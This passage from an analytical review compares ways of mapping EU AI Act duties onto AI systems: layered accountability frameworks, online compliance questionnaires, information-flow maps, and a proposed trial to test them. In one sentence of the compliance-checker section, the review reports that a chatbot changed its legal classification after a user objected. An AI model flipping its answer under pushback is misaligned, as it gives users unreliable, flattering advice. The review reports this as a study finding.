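| The Act doesn't clearly separate training data from data in use | Article 3 defines them separately; Articles 10 and 26(4) set different duties | Only in places, such as documents that a provider's system retrieves |
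| Little guidance on systems that keep learning | Article 15(4) requires providers to deal with biased outputs that influence later inputs | Partly: the duty is general |
| No rules on consent or users' control of their data | The GDPR applies alongside the Act | Not in EU law as a whole |
| No redress for vulnerable people | Article 85 allows complaints to authorities; Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation | Partly: the Act itself gives no right to compensation |
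| No explicit requirement that decision rules meet ethical standards | Articles 9 and 14 reach these rules indirectly | Yes |

Their reference for data sharing, Article 69(5), is also wrong, because Article 69 concerns member states' access to a pool of experts.

The gap on decision rules is the best supported, and it matches the earlier finding that no article deals specifically with the policy layer. Tomić and Štimac identified it by listing decision rules as an issue, in a scheme that has no policy layer. An analyst therefore doesn't need four layers to notice the problem, although a separate policy layer makes it harder to overlook.

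### Layers for accountability and justice

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, start from the people who have to answer for a system. Their Layered Accountability Architecture Framework is for applications built on language models, and its four layers run from the model outwards:

- **Provenance** covers the model's identity, version and training, for which its supplier answers.
- **Application logic** covers retrieval, prompts and filters, for which the developer and the organisation using the system answer.
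- **Human oversight** covers review by a professional, such as a credit officer.
- **Governance and redress** covers audits, incidents and complaints, for which the organisation using the system answers.

At every layer, the organisations need records that let someone reconstruct a decision, a named person who answers for it, and monitoring after release.

Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often fails between provenance and application logic, because an organisation can give orders to its own staff but not to its model supplier. The builder of the loan system had this problem with the supplier of the payslip model.

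They are also stricter than the AI Act about cut-offs. In one of their examples, a system checks a medical answer against clinical guidelines. The guidelines support three of the answer's four claims, so it scores 0.75, which is below the cut-off of 0.85, and it goes to a reviewer. They treat the choice of 0.85 as an accountability decision and require a record of the reasons for it. The Act doesn't clearly require the bank to keep such a record.

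A review of earlier research found 4,512 records in five databases and included 122 studies. It rated 28 of these as high quality, 71 as medium and 23 as purely conceptual. Techniques close to the model, such as retrieval and logging, were the most mature. Methods for oversight and governance were less developed, although the law is most specific about oversight and monitoring. This is a good reason to study what happens outside the software, but it doesn't show that these four layers are the best way to do so.

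They also compared their framework with 14 others on seven criteria and found that only theirs met all seven. They chose the criteria and scored the frameworks themselves, without a second independent rater. None of the 15 frameworks has any reported validation in real use, and they do not claim that their own is effective.

The paper describes a case that would count against its framework, in which every record and reviewer is in place but people object to the decision rule itself. The bank's 10% cut-off could be such a case, since the bank might document it perfectly and still turn away too many sound borrowers. The framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't cover agents.

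*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes normative, data, model and governance layers, beginning with whether an organisation should use AI at all. The organisation would first exclude any use that fails minimum requirements on rights, however accurate it is, and then compare the remaining options. A low default rate, for example, wouldn't justify a bank's use of a system that gives applicants no way to correct errors. The normative layer therefore allows for not using AI, an option that the data, model, policy and interface layers lack.

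Ahn also recognises that the same score can lead to harsher or lighter penalties depending on an organisation's operating rules, but doesn't give those rules a layer. The closest thing to a policy layer in the proposal is an "execution gate", which would block an agent's actions outside preset limits, much like the bank's refund limit. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no implementation or experiment.

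*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) uses "layers" to mean aspects of the rules rather than parts of a system. It compares the AI Act with an American risk framework and an international management standard across five layers: the purpose of the rules, what they govern, how they define risk, which controls they require and what counts as evidence. This could help a company avoid collecting the same evidence three times, but it wouldn't help an engineer find a faulty component. Dhiman has not tested the scheme in field studies either.

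The next table shows where some problems with the loan system would fall in each scheme. The placements are interpretations, and "none" means the scheme has no obvious place for the problem.

| Problem | Data, model, policy, interface | Tomić and Štimac | Chaturvedi and colleagues | Ahn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads weekly pay | Model | Decision model | Provenance | Model |
| The rule that refers mismatched incomes is missing | Policy | Decision model | Application logic | None |
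| The clerk's screen shows only "refused" | Interface | Interface | Human oversight | Model or governance |
| A server failure brings back old settings | None | None | None | None |
| A refused applicant has nowhere to complain | None | None | Governance and redress | Governance |
| The bank shouldn't automate this decision | None | Decision model, in part | None | Normative |

None of the schemes has a layer for infrastructure. In the farm worker's case, an analyst who recorded only the missing rule would leave the bank open to another faulty restoration next year.

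The people an AI system affects are also hard to assign to a layer. Tomić and Štimac list vulnerable people under the interface, though a loan applicant may never see the interface. Chaturvedi and colleagues place the applicant outside the layers, as someone to whom the organisations must answer. Ahn wants affected people to take part in design decisions.

The drawback of adding a governance layer is that an engineer can't easily swap one complaints procedure for another and run the same applications again, as they can with a model. The four functional layers are therefore better for locating a technical fault, while the scheme by Chaturvedi and colleagues is better for finding where an applicant can complain. A bank could use the functional layers for its tests and keep a separate list of its duties to applicants.

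### Questionnaires by role and risk class

Many companies will probably use a simpler method, an online questionnaire that asks what the system does and who is using it. The answers determine a risk class and a list of duties. The most visited of these tools in a recent study had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 checkers and selected 12 for *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Six were questionnaires in which each answer determines the next question, two were questionnaires with fixed questions, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as documentation or test results. The table shows how many of each kind covered each of three groups of articles.

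| Type of checker | Prohibited uses and high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) | Deployers' duties (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2, without Article 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Chatbot | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Technical analysis | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2, one without Article 12 | 0 of 2 |

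The questionnaires mostly stop after classification, where an analysis by layer begins. This makes sense because a company can answer a question about its system's purpose in a minute, but nobody can judge ten years of loan records from a few yes-or-no answers. The technical tools, by contrast, examine evidence about the parts but don't establish whether the high-risk duties apply.

Tao and colleagues also entered six invented cases into each of the eight questionnaires, including a provider's CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, which produced 48 reports. Only four of the questionnaires produced reports that included the user's legal role, and only two produced reports that included whether the product was a model or a system. A bank that gets a list of duties without learning its role may start preparing technical documentation that the builder owes, and overlook its own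 duty to assign competent clerks.

The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of the sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is unavoidable, because the law depends on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often didn't identify which missing fact would settle the matter. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction a user could carry out. Most of the 168 did state a duty, though, which may be all a classification tool is meant to do.

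Some answers were wrong or unstable. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only remote identification by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on one language model classified a system as prohibited, but classified the same system as high-risk when running on a newer model. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its answer after the user objected.

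The study is good evidence that a company shouldn't rely on these questionnaires alone. It is weaker evidence for dividing a system into layers, because Tao and colleagues didn't test a layered tool. They also didn't observe real users or draw up a definitive list of correct duties for each case. They selected the checkers in September 2025, so some may have improved since then.

### Maps of information flow

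An information-flow map follows a decision from start to finish. The method that Brännström and colleagues used in their recruitment audit has "sites", where information is available, and "channels", which turn it into something else. For the loan system, a short map would be:

payslip → income → probability → recommendation → decision

The four arrows are the payslip model, the scoring formula, the cut-off and the clerk. For each arrow, the analyst records who is responsible, what information they have and how the result could depart from its intended function. The analyst then traces possible errors forward and possible harms backward. A step on both paths may be a cause.

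Such a map can show misunderstandings that a list of parts would probably leave out. In the recruitment tool, a chatbot interviewed candidates and recorded their answers, but separate models did the scoring. The candidates in the study knew that AI would evaluate them, but they thought the chatbot would do it. An analyst might correctly place the chat in the interface layer and the scoring in the model layer without asking what the candidates believed.

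The maps also use the same notation for people and software. Brännström and colleagues mapped the municipality's existing hiring process before adding the tool to it. In high-volume recruitment, staff relied heavily on candidates' self-recorded videos, which gave weight to appearance and language and so risked bias even without AI. An employer needs to compare the process with and without the tool to judge whether it would make hiring fairer, and an analysis of the tool's layers wouldn't provide that comparison.

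Loops, such as an agent's memory or retraining on past decisions, are a problem for this method because its formal rules don't allow a result to feed back into an earlier step. An analyst would have to draw a new copy of the map for each round.

Mapping also takes far more work than a questionnaire. The researchers held four interviews about the tool and ten about the municipality's recruitment, watched a demonstration and read both organisations' documents. Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and documentation routines and was using the findings to train staff. Participants found the process demanding but useful.

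That is better evidence of practical value than exists for any of the layered schemes, but it comes from one organisation that was already interested in responsible AI. The study had no comparison group, so an ordinary audit with fourteen interviews might have led to the same changes. Brännström and colleagues didn't measure how many duties the map revealed or how long it took to find them.

### What a trial would have to measure

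None of these works shows that people who use layers find duties faster or more accurately. Paul and Nandy's software saved time by automating an audit, not by dividing the system differently.

A useful trial would give lawyers and engineers the same case files, such as the loan system and the hiring system. Researchers would randomly assign each person to use the four layers, a questionnaire, an information-flow map or just the text of the Act, and everyone would get the same amount of training time. A separate panel of lawyers would agree in advance which duties apply in each case and who owes them.

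The researchers would have to measure both how many of the duties people find and how many of their answers are wrong. Suppose the panel lists 20 duties. A participant who names 18 duties, 15 of them correct, has found 75% of the panel's list, and 83% of her answers are right. Another who names 30, with 18 correct, has found 90% of the list, but only 60% of his answers are right. His wrong answers might create a lot of unnecessary work for his company. The researchers should also record how long people took, whether they named the right organisation, and how far people using the same method agreed with each other.

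The trial wouldn't need to be very large. If participants' scores typically differ from their group's average by about 15 percentage points, 36 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two methods. Four groups would need 144 people, or somewhat more to allow for several comparisons.

The panel's list would be the hardest part. Tao and colleagues avoided making one because the right answer depends on detailed facts and exceptions. The panel could mark disputed duties and leave them out of the main score. It shouldn't organise the list by layer, since that would favour the people using layers.

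The results should also be separated by type of duty. People using the four layers might be better at noticing an undocumented cut-off but worse at remembering quality management or the fundamental rights assessment, which don't belong to any one layer. An average score could hide both effects. The case files should include a fault that arises between layers, such as the recruiters interviewing only the people at the top of a sorted list, to test whether using the layers makes people overlook it.

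Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step for their framework, which is to take documented failures and ask which layer would have caught each one. Several analysts could do this independently and compare their answers. If they often disagreed, the categories would need revising before anyone paid for a trial. Agreement would show only that the categories are clear, because published accounts of a failure can't establish what a layer would have caught, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out.
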